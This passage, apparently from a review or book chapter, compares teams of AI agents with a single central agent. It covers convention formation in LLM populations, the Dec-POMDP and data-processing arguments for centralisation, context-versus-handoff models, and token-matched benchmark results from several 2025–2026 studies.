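No agent in this game prefers red or knows how many others wear it. Blue would have been just as stable, and chance events early on determine which colour everyone ends up wearing. Once everyone wears red, agents see no other colour and have no reason to change.

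### Language models that settle on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran a similar game with language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. Each population had 24 copies of one model. In each interaction, two randomly selected agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw its last five interactions, and its prompt never mentioned a population.

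With all four models tested, the whole population came to use a single letter. Three of the models took at most about 15 rounds, and Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 also agreed on one letter, as did populations choosing from the entire alphabet.

The winning letters were not random. Llama 3.1 populations favoured M over Q, although the model picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 first moves, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. In the 2024 preprint of the same title, M beat Q, X beat Y and Alice beat Bob in all 40 runs, but F beat J in only 24 of 40. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so that pair is weak evidence of a bias.

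Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the third interaction. A Llama 3.1 agent that has played M against Q and then Q against M chooses M next 85 per cent of the time. If the letters are swapped, an unbiased agent would choose Q just as often, but the Llama agent does so only 45 per cent of the time. The individual model is therefore biased, but the bias shows only with mixed histories, which come from playing with others, so a developer who tested single agents with an empty history would miss it.

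Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly populations held to a convention by adding agents that always used the other name. In one case, a convention was overturned when these agents made up about 2 per cent of the population, while in another it took 67 per cent. With Llama 3.1, populations that started on the weaker name switched without any such agents. Experiments with people had suggested a threshold of around 25 per cent, so none of these models is a reliable guide to how a human group would behave.

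In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg (2025) doubt that any of this is spontaneous and argue that models may be repeating what they have read about coordination games. Barrie and Törnberg showed the game's rules to 14 models. Most recognised it as a coordination game and answered that a player should repeat a successful choice, but fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. They also object that the simulation's code cuts an agent's list of names down to the last one that matched, which makes further matches more likely by construction.

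In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend the update rule as standard in this type of experiment. They also asked models whether they thought they were playing one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent. Models that stuck to their first successful name, as they recommended when asked, would make general agreement harder, because different pairs would stick to different names. A few stubborn agents also changed the outcome, which they could not have done if the models were replaying a remembered one.

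The reply is convincing on the main point here. Agents that assume they have a single partner cannot be aiming at agreement across a population, so no agent represents the agreement that results. Barrie and Törnberg's objection is stronger against using such populations to learn about human societies, since knowledge from the training data could affect how each agent plays even if it does not determine the final outcome.

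### Weak emergence

The philosopher Mark Bedau introduced the term "weak emergence" in 1997 for outcomes that follow from a system's rules and starting conditions but are predictable only by running the system step by step. A common example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. The rules fit in a few lines, but no general method can determine whether a given starting pattern will ever die out.

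Weak emergence is a more modest claim than strong emergence, which holds that the whole has powers its parts and their interactions don't explain. In the T-shirt game, the outcome of an even start is weakly emergent, because someone has to trace who met whom to learn which colour wins. The short calculation above is enough to show that one colour will take over, so that fact is not weakly emergent.

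Critics object that this definition describes our knowledge more than the system. In the stick-pulling experiment, for example, Ijspeert and colleagues began with real robots and a detailed simulation, then found that they could predict the same results from a few probabilities. Lerman, Galstyan and colleagues went further and described the group's behaviour with a set of differential equations. If that behaviour was emergent only until someone found the equations, it stopped being emergent without any change in the robots. Defenders can reply that for some systems, including the Game of Life, no general shortcut exists, and that this is a fact about the system. The reply is sound, but it does not cover systems for which a shortcut may exist but has not been found.

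Weak emergence also does not depend on whether the group succeeds. Four robots that each hold a different stick forever are as good an example of it as four that clear the arena. It differs from emergent capability, too, because a capability can be emergent and still entirely predictable, as when two robots pull out a stick together. Flint Ashery and colleagues use "emergence" in a third sense, for coordination that arises from local interactions without any central institution. Evidence for one kind of emergence is not evidence for the others, so anyone measuring emergence has to specify which kind they mean.

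### Aiming at a chosen goal

The main practical objection to self-organisation is that designers cannot easily find rules that produce the result they want, though they can run a given set of rules to see what they produce. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues point out that self-organised systems need not be adaptive or even cooperative. Self-organisation is useful in social insects because natural selection kept the forms that worked. Ijspeert and colleagues conceded that a lack of rigorous design methods had kept self-organised control from wider use in robotics.

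A fast predictive model lets a designer search through the possible rules for a group of robots and choose a waiting time or a group size before building anything. The model treats finding a stick or bumping into another robot as an event with a certain probability, which depends on measurements such as the robots' speed and the size of the arena. Researchers could take all of these measurements with two robots. The model ran at least 300 times faster than the detailed simulation, and most results from the real robots fell within one standard deviation of its predictions.

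The method is limited by its assumption that the robots spread evenly over the arena. When the robots called for help, Ijspeert and colleagues also had to adjust two of the probabilities by hand to match the simulation. They accept that robots meeting by chance will always waste time that coordinated robots would save, in exchange for a system that needs no central control and can easily gain or lose members.

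Designers can also depart from nature. Computer scientists borrowed the ants' method for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Artificial ants build tours and mark the links they used, more strongly for shorter tours. Designers make the marks fade much faster than real pheromone to keep the artificial ants from getting stuck as real ants do. Typically, a link loses half its mark each round, so a link that no ant uses keeps less than a thousandth of its mark after ten rounds.

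By 2000, refined versions were competitive with the best general-purpose methods for this problem, according to Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz. The approach did poorly, however, on problems generated uniformly at random, where good solutions have few parts in common. Although the ants follow local rules, the system is usually centralized, with one program running all the ants and updating the marks after every round.

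Finally, designers can let agents learn their rules. Doran listed learning as one of three sources of cooperation, along with explicit design and evolution. Its best-known successes came in competitive games around 2019. OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek, and the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes without being programmed to. In the same year, OpenAI's team of five agents beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. Recent work extends this approach to language-model teams that learn how to organise themselves. Learning solves part of the aiming problem, because the designer specifies a reward instead of the rules. In hide-and-seek, however, the reward depended on how the whole team did, and during training a component with access to the entire game helped to judge each agent's play. Training therefore supplied the shared goal and the overall view that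 the agents lacked while playing.

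## The view that one central agent can do as much

In hide-and-seek, a component with access to the entire game helped to train agents that could observe only part of it. According to the fourth view, such a component could have controlled all the agents and done at least as well. Supporters of this view accept that groups can do things their members cannot, but they attribute this to a group's ability to observe more, do more at once and use more computing time. They deny that spreading the decisions over several agents adds anything.

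### One controller can copy any team

Suppose a team has n members, and member i follows a rule πᵢ that maps its own history hᵢ (what it has seen and done so far) to its next action. Now give one controller everything the members see and let it move everything they move. It can keep a separate record of each member's history, work out what each member would do, and carry out all the actions at once:

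controller's action = (π₁(h₁), π₂(h₂), …, πₙ(hₙ))

The controller then behaves as the team would in every situation. If the members send each other messages, the controller can compute those too. Since every team has a controller that matches it, the best controller does at least as well as the best team.

A central agent can also do better than separate agents, because its choice for one member can depend on what another member sees. Suppose A and B are carrying a couch upstairs, and each sees only whether its own end is clear, which happens half the time, independently of the other end. They should both push if both ends are clear and both hold otherwise. If they can't communicate, their best rule is always to hold, which is right in three cases out of four but never gets the couch upstairs. If either pushes whenever its own end is clear, the pair is right in at most two cases out of four.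 A controller that sees both ends and directs both carriers is always right, and A and B can do equally well if each can tell the other when its end is clear.

The original couch, which is too heavy for one agent, is an even simpler case for a controller with two pairs of arms. The controller chooses "lift" for both pairs, so it needs no mutual belief and has no partner who might wait. Moving the couch is still an emergent capability of A and B, but on the central view this shows only that the job needs more arms than one agent has.

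### Planning for several agents is harder

The standard model of a team with a shared goal and separate information is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. "Partially observable" means that the agents' observations may not reveal the state. "Decentralised" means that each agent receives its own observations and must choose its actions from its own history. The model also specifies the probabilities of each next state and observation, the number of steps, and a single reward for the whole team. A solution is a set of rules, one for each agent, that together earn the highest expected reward.

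*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) applies this model to language models, where an observation is usually a prompt in ordinary language and the agent's history has to fit into a limited context window.

With one agent, the model becomes an ordinary POMDP, which is easier to solve. The couch on the stairs shows why. Each agent has two possible observations and two actions. Over five steps, a rule has to specify an action for each of the 31 sequences of observations an agent might have had, so each agent has 2³¹ possible rules and the pair has 2⁶², or about 4.6 billion billion, combinations.

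A controller that sees both ends has more plans to choose from, but it can find the best one without comparing whole plans. It starts at the last step, finds the best pair of actions for each joint history, and works backwards. There are about 70,000 joint histories, with four pairs of actions to compare at each. The team's planner cannot use this method, because what A should do after seeing "clear, clear, blocked" depends on what B is doing, and A does not know what B has seen. A's best choice therefore depends on B's whole rule, so the planner has to choose both rules together.

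Some methods are better than trying every combination, but there is a limit to how much they can help. Daniel Bernstein, Shlomo Zilberstein and Neil Immerman proved in 2000 that, for a limited number of steps, the problem is NEXP-hard even with two agents. It is therefore at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size. The one-agent version is in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, which researchers believe is smaller than NEXP.

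The extra difficulty arises because information is divided among the members. If they could share every observation instantly and without penalty, each could work out the controller's plan and carry out its own part.

This result covers the worst cases, and many real teams seem to have it easier. *Challenges for Multi-Agent Coordination Theory Based on Empirical Observations* (Lesser and Corkill, 2014) describes how Ping Xuan and Lesser first solved the central version of a problem, in which every agent had to report its state to the others at every step. They then found that, at least in examples with two agents, they could drop many of these reports without losing anything. When agents instead guessed the likely states of the others, they needed far fewer messages and did only slightly worse.

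Lesser and Corkill think that most agents depend on each other less than a description of the problem suggests, and that teams can survive most bad coordination decisions. They found that simple strategies work well when agents have very little or very much to do, and that elaborate ones are useful when the workload is moderate. This weakens the complexity result as an argument against teams, but it does not count against central planning, since Xuan and Lesser's method began with a central plan.

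### A summary cannot add information

Tran and Kiela apply a version of the argument to teams of language models. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context that a single agent would have, and M the messages that reach the agent that answers. The team computes M from C, perhaps with some randomness.

Mutual information, I(Y;X), measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, usually in bits. We can split the information in C and M together in two ways:

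I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; M | C)
I(Y; C, M) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M)

The bar means "given". Someone who already knows C learns nothing more about Y from M, since M comes from C alone. So I(Y; M | C) is zero, and

I(Y; C) = I(Y; M) + I(Y; C | M) ≥ I(Y; M)

This is the data processing inequality. The term I(Y; C | M) is the information about Y that the messages lost. If there are four equally likely answers and the context C determines which is right, C carries two bits about Y. A summary that only rules out two of the answers carries one bit, and an agent that sees nothing else has to guess between the remaining two.

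Tran and Kiela then show that the single agent also makes no more errors, by a form of the simulation argument. Let q(m|c) be the probability that the team produces message m from context c, and let δ_M be the last agent's rule for answering from m. A single agent can answer from c with the rule

δ_C(ŷ | c) = Σₘ q(m | c) δ_M(ŷ | m)

The central agent writes the team's message to itself and then answers as the last agent would have. It makes exactly as many errors as the team, and it might make fewer if it used C better.

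Neither step of the proof involves a budget. Tran and Kiela used equal budgets in their experiments, where one agent generally matched or beat the teams on questions that link several facts. The proof compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, a premise they call "perfect context utilization". Real agents also have to work out answers from the information they have. Someone asked for the prime factors of 8,051 already has all the information needed, so the message "83 × 97" adds none, but it saves some arithmetic.

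Tran and Kiela also consider an agent that reads its context badly, so that it effectively works from C̃, a damaged version of C. The inequality still ranks C above both M and C̃, but it does not rank C̃ against M. A team whose members each read a short part well may then give better answers than one agent that reads everything badly.

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, prove a more general version for decisions of any kind. Their team is a network without loops. Information enters from outside, either as a signal that all the agents share, such as the prompt, or as a private signal, such as the result of one agent's database search. The agents pass messages, and the last one takes an action A, which costs ℓ(A,Y) if the truth is Y. Let E be all the information from outside and V(E) the lowest expected cost that any decision-maker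 could achieve with E. Then

expected ℓ(A,Y) ≥ V(E)

The truth can affect the team's action only through E, so a central decision-maker that sees E and reasons perfectly does at least as well as the team. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls this decision-maker a "centralized oracle", which is a fair description.

Ao and colleagues also measure how much is lost when agents communicate. Suppose the last agent reports a probability for each possible answer and receives a penalty of −log of the probability it gave to the right one. If it has to work from M instead of some fuller information H, its expected penalty rises by I(Y; H | M), the same kind of lost information as before. In a relay, the losses at each handoff add up.

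If all the agents work from the same evidence and the last one reads a message of limited size, designing the best team reduces to finding the best way to compress the evidence into that message. Labels such as planner and critic make no difference. This reduction no longer holds when agents have private signals, because an agent may then need to act so as to tell the others what it knows. The central decision-maker still does at least as well as the team, since by assumption it sees the private signals too.

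New information from outside, such as the results of running a program's tests, can lower the minimum achievable loss. A critic that only rereads the transcript cannot lower it, because it adds no new information.

Ao and colleagues tested this on 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7 per cent correctly alone, 43.5 per cent in a relay of three agents and 22.5 per cent in a relay of five, which is no better than guessing. A three-agent relay that passed on probabilities scored 75.2 per cent. The theorem allows a relay to lose nothing, so these losses came from poor messages and are not inherent to delegation. On questions about an artificial knowledge base, the model's accuracy rose from 24.3 to 82.7 per cent when it had a tool, as expected when new information comes in.

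### What the argument takes for granted

The controller in these proofs has advantages that a real one may lack. One is that sending it information uses no resources. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) includes a task in which one agent knows an error code, and another has a manual with a yes-or-no decision for each of 64 codes, half of them yes. Alone, each agent would put the chance of "yes" at 50 per cent, so combining their estimates does not help. Sending the code takes six bits and settles the question, whereas sending the manual takes 64. This task therefore needs little communication if the agent with the manual makes the decision. Collecting the raw video from a hundred robots could take more resources than the better decision would justify.

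The controller also needs unlimited attention and memory. To copy ten members, it has to hold ten histories. If each member adds 400 tokens per step, the controller's context grows by 4,000 tokens per step, and once its context window is full, it has to drop something a member would have kept. Even before then, it may use a long context less well than a short one.

A central controller can copy only the members whose observations it is allowed to see, which usually requires all the members to have the same owner. If the members' goals conflict, somebody must also decide what the controller should maximise.

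A central agent can also be too slow. If observations reach it a second late, its information is out of date, and a robot about to hit a wall may do better to decide for itself. A single agent also takes longer to reason because it works through its thoughts in sequence. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord of agent swarms, groups of AI agents that work in parallel. A swarm of four needed about twice as many tokens as one agent to perform equally well, which makes it more expensive for anyone paying by the token. But each member used only half as many tokens as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time.

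Finally, the controller must not fail. If it stops, every arm stops, whereas nine members of a team of ten may carry on without the tenth. A backup controller helps, but it must detect that the first has failed, and over an unreliable connection it cannot tell whether the controller has failed or a message was lost.

Even with these exceptions, much software needs only one decision-maker. Aylett, Brazier and colleagues (1998), in *Agent Systems and Applications*, the report of a panel that included Jennings, give a payroll system as an example. Such a system benefits from a modular design, which ordinary objects provide, but it needs neither distribution nor intelligence, and agents would only add communication. A multi-agent system is also excessive if a look-up table at each point of a network solves the problem.

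The panel did not think that wanting modularity, speed or reliability by itself required a multi-agent system, and neither did a problem too large for one agent's resources. Their good cases for one were mostly problems where intelligent parts are in different places, no agent can see the whole, or the information belongs to several organisations. They mention Huberman's "thermal economy", which critics said gave worse results than a single controller. The panel thought the worse results might have been justified if the system had several owners, but it had only one.

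### The reply from depth and width

Some researchers reply that the advantage of teams over a single agent increases as tasks grow. The best-known theorem on this is by Tang and others (in a different paper from *Empty Commitments*). Anchan and Sen restate it in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026). In their version, a task has d steps in sequence (its depth), and each step makes w demands at once (its width). An agent meets each demand with probability u, so it gets a step right with probability σ = uʷ. A single agent completes the task with probability σᵈ.

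In the team, N agents answer each step independently. If at least one is right, a selector picks a right answer with probability r. In the form that the theorem's proofs use, the team succeeds with probability

[r(1 − (1 − σ)ᴺ)]ᵈ

With σ = 0.9, three agents and r = 0.98, the team gets a step right with probability 0.98 × (1 − 0.1³), or about 0.979. Over 10 steps, the team succeeds 81 per cent of the time and the single agent 35 per cent. Over 50 steps, the team succeeds 35 per cent of the time and the single agent about 0.5 per cent. As long as the team is better at each step, the ratio of its success rate to the single agent's grows without limit as the number of steps increases.

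The team's advantage also grows with width. If each step makes twice as many demands, σ falls to 0.81, and over 10 steps the team succeeds 76 per cent of the time against 12 per cent for the single agent. This raises the ratio from 2.3 to 6.3. The ratio can never exceed (rN)ᵈ, because when each agent is rarely right, N agents are at most N times as likely as one agent to include one that is right.

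Anchan and Sen accept the mathematics but point out that this team does not divide the work. Every agent attempts every step, so the gain comes from having three tries instead of one, and the team uses three times as many calls. A single agent could also try each step three times and pick the best answer, or think for longer.

The theorem also assumes that the agents fail independently, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Suppose the copies all succeed or all fail in half of all cases. With the numbers above, even an unlimited number of them would get a step right only 93.1 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent if they were independent. Their chance of getting 50 steps right in a row would be about 3 per cent instead of 36. The theorem is a good argument for making several attempts at each step, but a central service can do that too.

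### Crowded contexts and handoffs

Anchan and Sen address the premise of unlimited attention in their own model, which compares what an agent loses by carrying a long context with what a team loses each time one agent hands work to another.

A task has L steps, and it succeeds only if every step does. A step with c tokens in its context fails with probability ε(c). It is convenient to use

g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c))

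because adding up g over the steps gives −log of the chance that they all succeed, so the system with the lower total is more likely to finish the task. The task description has c₀ tokens and each step adds k more, so a single agent has c₀ + kt tokens in its context at step t. In the team, a new agent takes over after every step, with only the task description, a summary of s tokens and the new material. Each handoff adds a fixed loss h for whatever the summary left out.

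If g rises in a straight line, g(c) = g₀ + λc, the team's advantage in total loss is

D(L) = (L − 1)(½λkL − λs − h)

The term ½λkL is the average extra loss from the single agent's growing context. The other two terms are the cost of reading and relying on a summary. The team wins when D(L) is positive, which is when

L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Their worked example is an agent that checks a ledger of transactions. The description has 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400, and a summary has 300. They choose g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c and h = 0.02 as plausible values. This gives λk = 0.002 and λs = 0.0015, so the threshold is 2 × 0.0215 / 0.002 = 21.5. One agent does better than the team up to 21 transactions, but not from 22 onward.

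Changing agents after every transaction is wasteful, though. For long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2h/λk), which here is 4.5. The formulas give these chances of completing the whole ledger without an error:

| Transactions | One agent | New agent after each transaction | New agent after every five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 71% |
| 50 | 6% | 22% | 41% |
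| 100 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 16% |

If a longer context does not make failure more likely, λ is zero and the team never does better than the single agent, however long the task. The central view describes this case. At the other extreme, Anchan and Sen point to work by Meyerson and others, whose agents completed a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle without an error. Fresh agents voted on each move, and the complete position of the disks passed from step to step, so the handoffs lost almost no information.

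Anchan and Sen tested their model on ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small model with public weights. The single agent's failure rate per step rose from 2.7 per cent with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71 per cent with over 36,000. They used these failure rates and a separate measurement of the handoff loss to predict that a team of agents, each handling five transactions, would outperform a single agent at about 10 transactions. With 20 transactions, the team got the final balance right on 64 per cent of ledgers and the single agent on 49 per cent. With 100, the team got 10 per cent right and the single agent got none.

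The test included no ledgers short enough that the single agent was expected to win, so it did not check the length at which the team starts to do better. The team also wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, mostly in handover notes, but about the same number on the longest. The test used only one small model, and with a model that handles long contexts better, the team would start to win only on longer ledgers.

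The kind of failure also matters. In an earlier trial, the same model's arithmetic hardly suffered when it did sums after up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. But with the most text, it omitted the required answer line from about a quarter of its responses, usually after getting the sum right. A program that reads only that line would count all of these responses as failures.

This reply is strong against a single agent that keeps everything in one growing context, but it does not show that several decision-makers are needed. Anchan and Sen note that one agent could clear its context from time to time and continue from its own notes. In their model this counts as a divided system, with the same handoff losses. The benefit comes from the fresh context, which one owner running one program can provide as often as necessary.

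### More agents, harder problems?

Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, argues that adding more agents is useful mainly for speed. He thinks that on harder problems, the gain from each additional agent shrinks very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs unless they find much better ways to divide up such problems.

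Naam says he has less experimental data than he would like, and his curves for a billion agents extrapolate from far smaller experiments. The introduction to his post also mentions that people widely credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That success is evidence that swarms can contribute to very hard problems, but not that one agent using the same amount of computation would have failed.

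Ord's analysis also finds diminishing returns, but milder ones. According to Clark, using ten times as many agents helps about as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. Ord had hoped for a lower figure, because returns this high suggest that swarms could make runaway AI self-improvement more likely. He and Naam agree that adding an agent helps less than giving the same tokens to one agent, but they disagree about how quickly the benefit falls.

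## Does a team beat one agent given the same resources?

Whether a team beats one agent with the same resources seems to depend on the task. On questions with short answers, one agent usually does at least as well as a team that uses the same number of tokens. On long tasks where the agents can measure their own progress, teams have beaten the same number of agents working separately, and in a few tests they have also beaten one agent given the team's whole budget.

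These experiments contradict each other partly because they compare the team with different baselines: the average member, the strongest member, the best of several independent tries, or one agent with the whole budget.

### Six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of them GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and their outputs go into the final answer without cross-checking. A centralised team has an orchestrator, the members of a decentralised team debate as equals, and a hybrid team combines the two. Anthropic withdrew one model before it could be tested on the last two sets of tasks, which left 260 configurations.

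The baseline is one agent with the whole budget. Kim and colleagues approximated this by giving the single agent more rounds of reasoning than each team member. The table shows the single agent's average score and the percentage by which two of the teams scored above or below it.

| Task | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
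| Web browsing | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

The 80.8 per cent gain on financial analysis is a relative increase, from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent. The average change over all the tasks and teams was −0.3 per cent, which can't be used to predict the change on any particular task.

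Records of the runs suggest why the two extremes differ. On a financial question, one agent could study regulation and news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In the Minecraft crafting tasks, a single agent asked to make a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the material into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and only a third agent did anything necessary.

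Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not counts of wrong answers. Across all tasks, independent teams failed 63 per cent of the time and single agents 53.4 per cent, a ratio of about 1.2. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents.

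The budgets were also less equal than they appear. Every system averaged 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but centralised teams had about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as single agents, with almost the same success rate. They must have used about three times as many tokens in total. The extra tokens favour the teams, which makes their losses on planning more convincing and their gains on finance less so.

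Kim and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the numbers of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measures of coordination such as overhead. On configurations not used to fit it, the equation explained 37.3 per cent of the variation in scores, or 41.3 per cent with a measure of ability based on the tasks themselves. An equation with only ability and the numbers of tools and agents explained 36.0 per cent, so the measures of coordination added very little.

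The full equation was better at ranking. It picked the best of the five architectures for 87 per cent of the left-out configurations, compared with 54 per cent for a rule based on ability alone and 20 per cent for a random choice. However, these configurations came from the same six sets of tasks. The equation had trouble predicting scores on a new set of tasks, so its choices may not hold for new kinds of work.

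### Counting the tokens

Tran and Kiela controlled resources more tightly by giving each system the same limit on thinking tokens, which the members of a team had to share. They tested four models (Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro) and five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for the single agent and three of the teams. In the relay, a planner splits the question into steps and workers take them in turn. The last column is the baseline of several independent tries.

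| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Relay | Debate | Separate answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

With 100 tokens the models barely reason, so the teams' lead there is not very informative. At 1,000 tokens the single agent leads by three points, and at 10,000 it is about level with two of the teams. The limit was only a maximum, and the single agent tended to use fewer thinking tokens than the teams. These results fit the data processing argument, which favours a single agent that uses its context perfectly.

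Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using one model and a limit of 1,000 tokens. The single agent still led when they replaced 30 per cent of the context's tokens with random ones, but the relay was clearly better at 70 per cent. When they added irrelevant sentences instead, the single agent stayed ahead.

Their rule split the team's token budget into equal shares in advance, so one worker could run out while another had tokens left. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) proposes a rule that is stricter but more favorable to teams. It counts everything any agent writes, including hidden reasoning and messages to other agents, against one limit shared by the whole team.

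Extra computing can go into drawing more independent samples, letting one agent think for longer, or letting agents read each other's work, and many comparisons mix these up. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) separates them and gives a rule for reading the results. A team's result shows that communication helped only if the team beat a baseline that used at least as many resources. If a baseline did just as well with no more resources than the team, that is enough to show that communication did not help.

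A study of debate by Choi and others illustrates the rule. Over 14 pairings of a model and a test, single answers were right 67.0 per cent of the time, five debating agents 71.5 per cent, and a vote among five independent answers 74.7 per cent. The debate's opening round already consisted of those five independent answers, so the agents would have done better to vote on them than to continue debating.

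Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared 516 team configurations from nine published studies with single-agent baselines. On average, the teams scored 3.2 points below a single answer, 5.1 points below a vote among several samples, and 1.2 points below baselines with matched resources. Of the 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline, 53 did not beat that baseline. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, however, so these averages do not describe the field as a whole. They also depend on what counts as a team. Tran and Kiela's relay is arguably a single chain of reasoning split into parts, and excluding it moves their teams' average from 0.7 points below the single agent to 0.2 points above it.

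In a new test, also in *PACE*, five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, debated 250 difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They got 56.7 per cent right using about 19,600 tokens per question, while a vote among 16 independent samples got 58.1 per cent right using about 14,000. The uncertainty is about five points either way, so debate may still have a small benefit. The test provides little evidence about longer thinking, because this model has no thinking mode and used slightly fewer tokens when asked to think more.

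Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tried a task where communication ought to help, because each of the five agents saw only part of the evidence. Debate scored 18.2 per cent, and voting among independent tries scored 7.7 per cent. Both were below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, because the evidence that all five agents shared pointed to a wrong answer. One agent with all the evidence scored 92.5 per cent using 777 tokens.

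### Passing on a discovery

The strongest results in favour of teams come from long tasks where agents can build on each other's findings. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid-world games. Each game has several levels and no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The agents were identical copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no leader or assigned roles. They wrote their findings in a shared log, and each had to claim a different approach at the start.

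Park and colleagues compared teams of communicating agents with the best result from the same number of separate agents. Over 25 games, teams of three won 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent for the best of three separate agents. Teams of five won 8.0 per cent, compared with 2.2 per cent for the best of five. It took 13 separate agents to match the teams of three and 33 to match the teams of five, or 4.3 and 6.6 times as many. The advantage is smaller in tokens, because agents that communicated used nearly twice as many as the same number that did not. The larger groups of separate agents still needed 3.8 and 4.9 times as many tokens as the teams.

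No single agent won the game LP85 in 64 attempts, but teams of five won it in 65 per cent of theirs. A single agent might still be able to win, since one that wins 4.6 per cent of its games would lose 64 in a row about one time in twenty. But at least one of five such agents working separately would win only about 21 per cent of the time, so luck probably doesn't explain the gap. Teams of five won only four of the 25 games, though, and most of the rest were too hard for this model in any arrangement.

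Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs three improvements, one after another. Agent A would need 1, 5 and 2 hours to find them, and agent B would need 4, 1 and 3. Working separately, both take 8 hours. If each passes on an improvement as soon as it finds one, they need only the faster time at each stage, which is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours. In general, if Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for stage j,

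separate agents: T = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ
team: T = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

A team that shares its discoveries can never take longer than the fastest of the same agents working separately. If discoveries happen at random at a constant rate, the difference grows quickly with the number of stages. For example, if a task has ten stages that each take one agent an hour on average, five agents working as a team for five hours finish it more than 99.9 per cent of the time. When the five work separately for the same five hours, at least one of them finishes only about 15 per cent of the time.

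In this model, however, one agent with 25 hours does exactly as well as the team. Sharing progress makes up for splitting the budget among five agents, but it does not beat an unsplit budget. The important comparison is therefore with one long-running agent, which Park and colleagues tested on two games. On LP85, an agent with five times the usual number of actions never got past 10 per cent at any level. On the other game, the team won 15 per cent of the time, five separate agents about 8 per cent, and the long-running agent never. Real agents apparently don't search afresh at each stage as the model assumes, perhaps because an agent that has started down a wrong path tends to stay on it. But Park and colleagues tested only these two games, and chose them because communication had helped there.

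Teams made similar gains on a packing problem, in which a program has to fit irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. Twenty teams of three and 60 single agents each had three hours, so the total agent-hours were equal. The best team scored 0.945 out of 1, compared with 0.883 for the best single agent and 0.894 for the previous record. In the winning run, one agent proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled squares, but its program was slow and the score barely improved for half an hour. Another agent read the idea in the log and wrote its own version without looking at the code, and that version was fast enough to work. A third agent then extended the rule to count contact with the rectangle's walls.

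In another test, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had 96 hours to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with 99.4 per cent accuracy. Working as a team, they wrote one of 1,957 bytes. The best of four separate agents reached 3,160 bytes, and the best human solution was 2,461 bytes.

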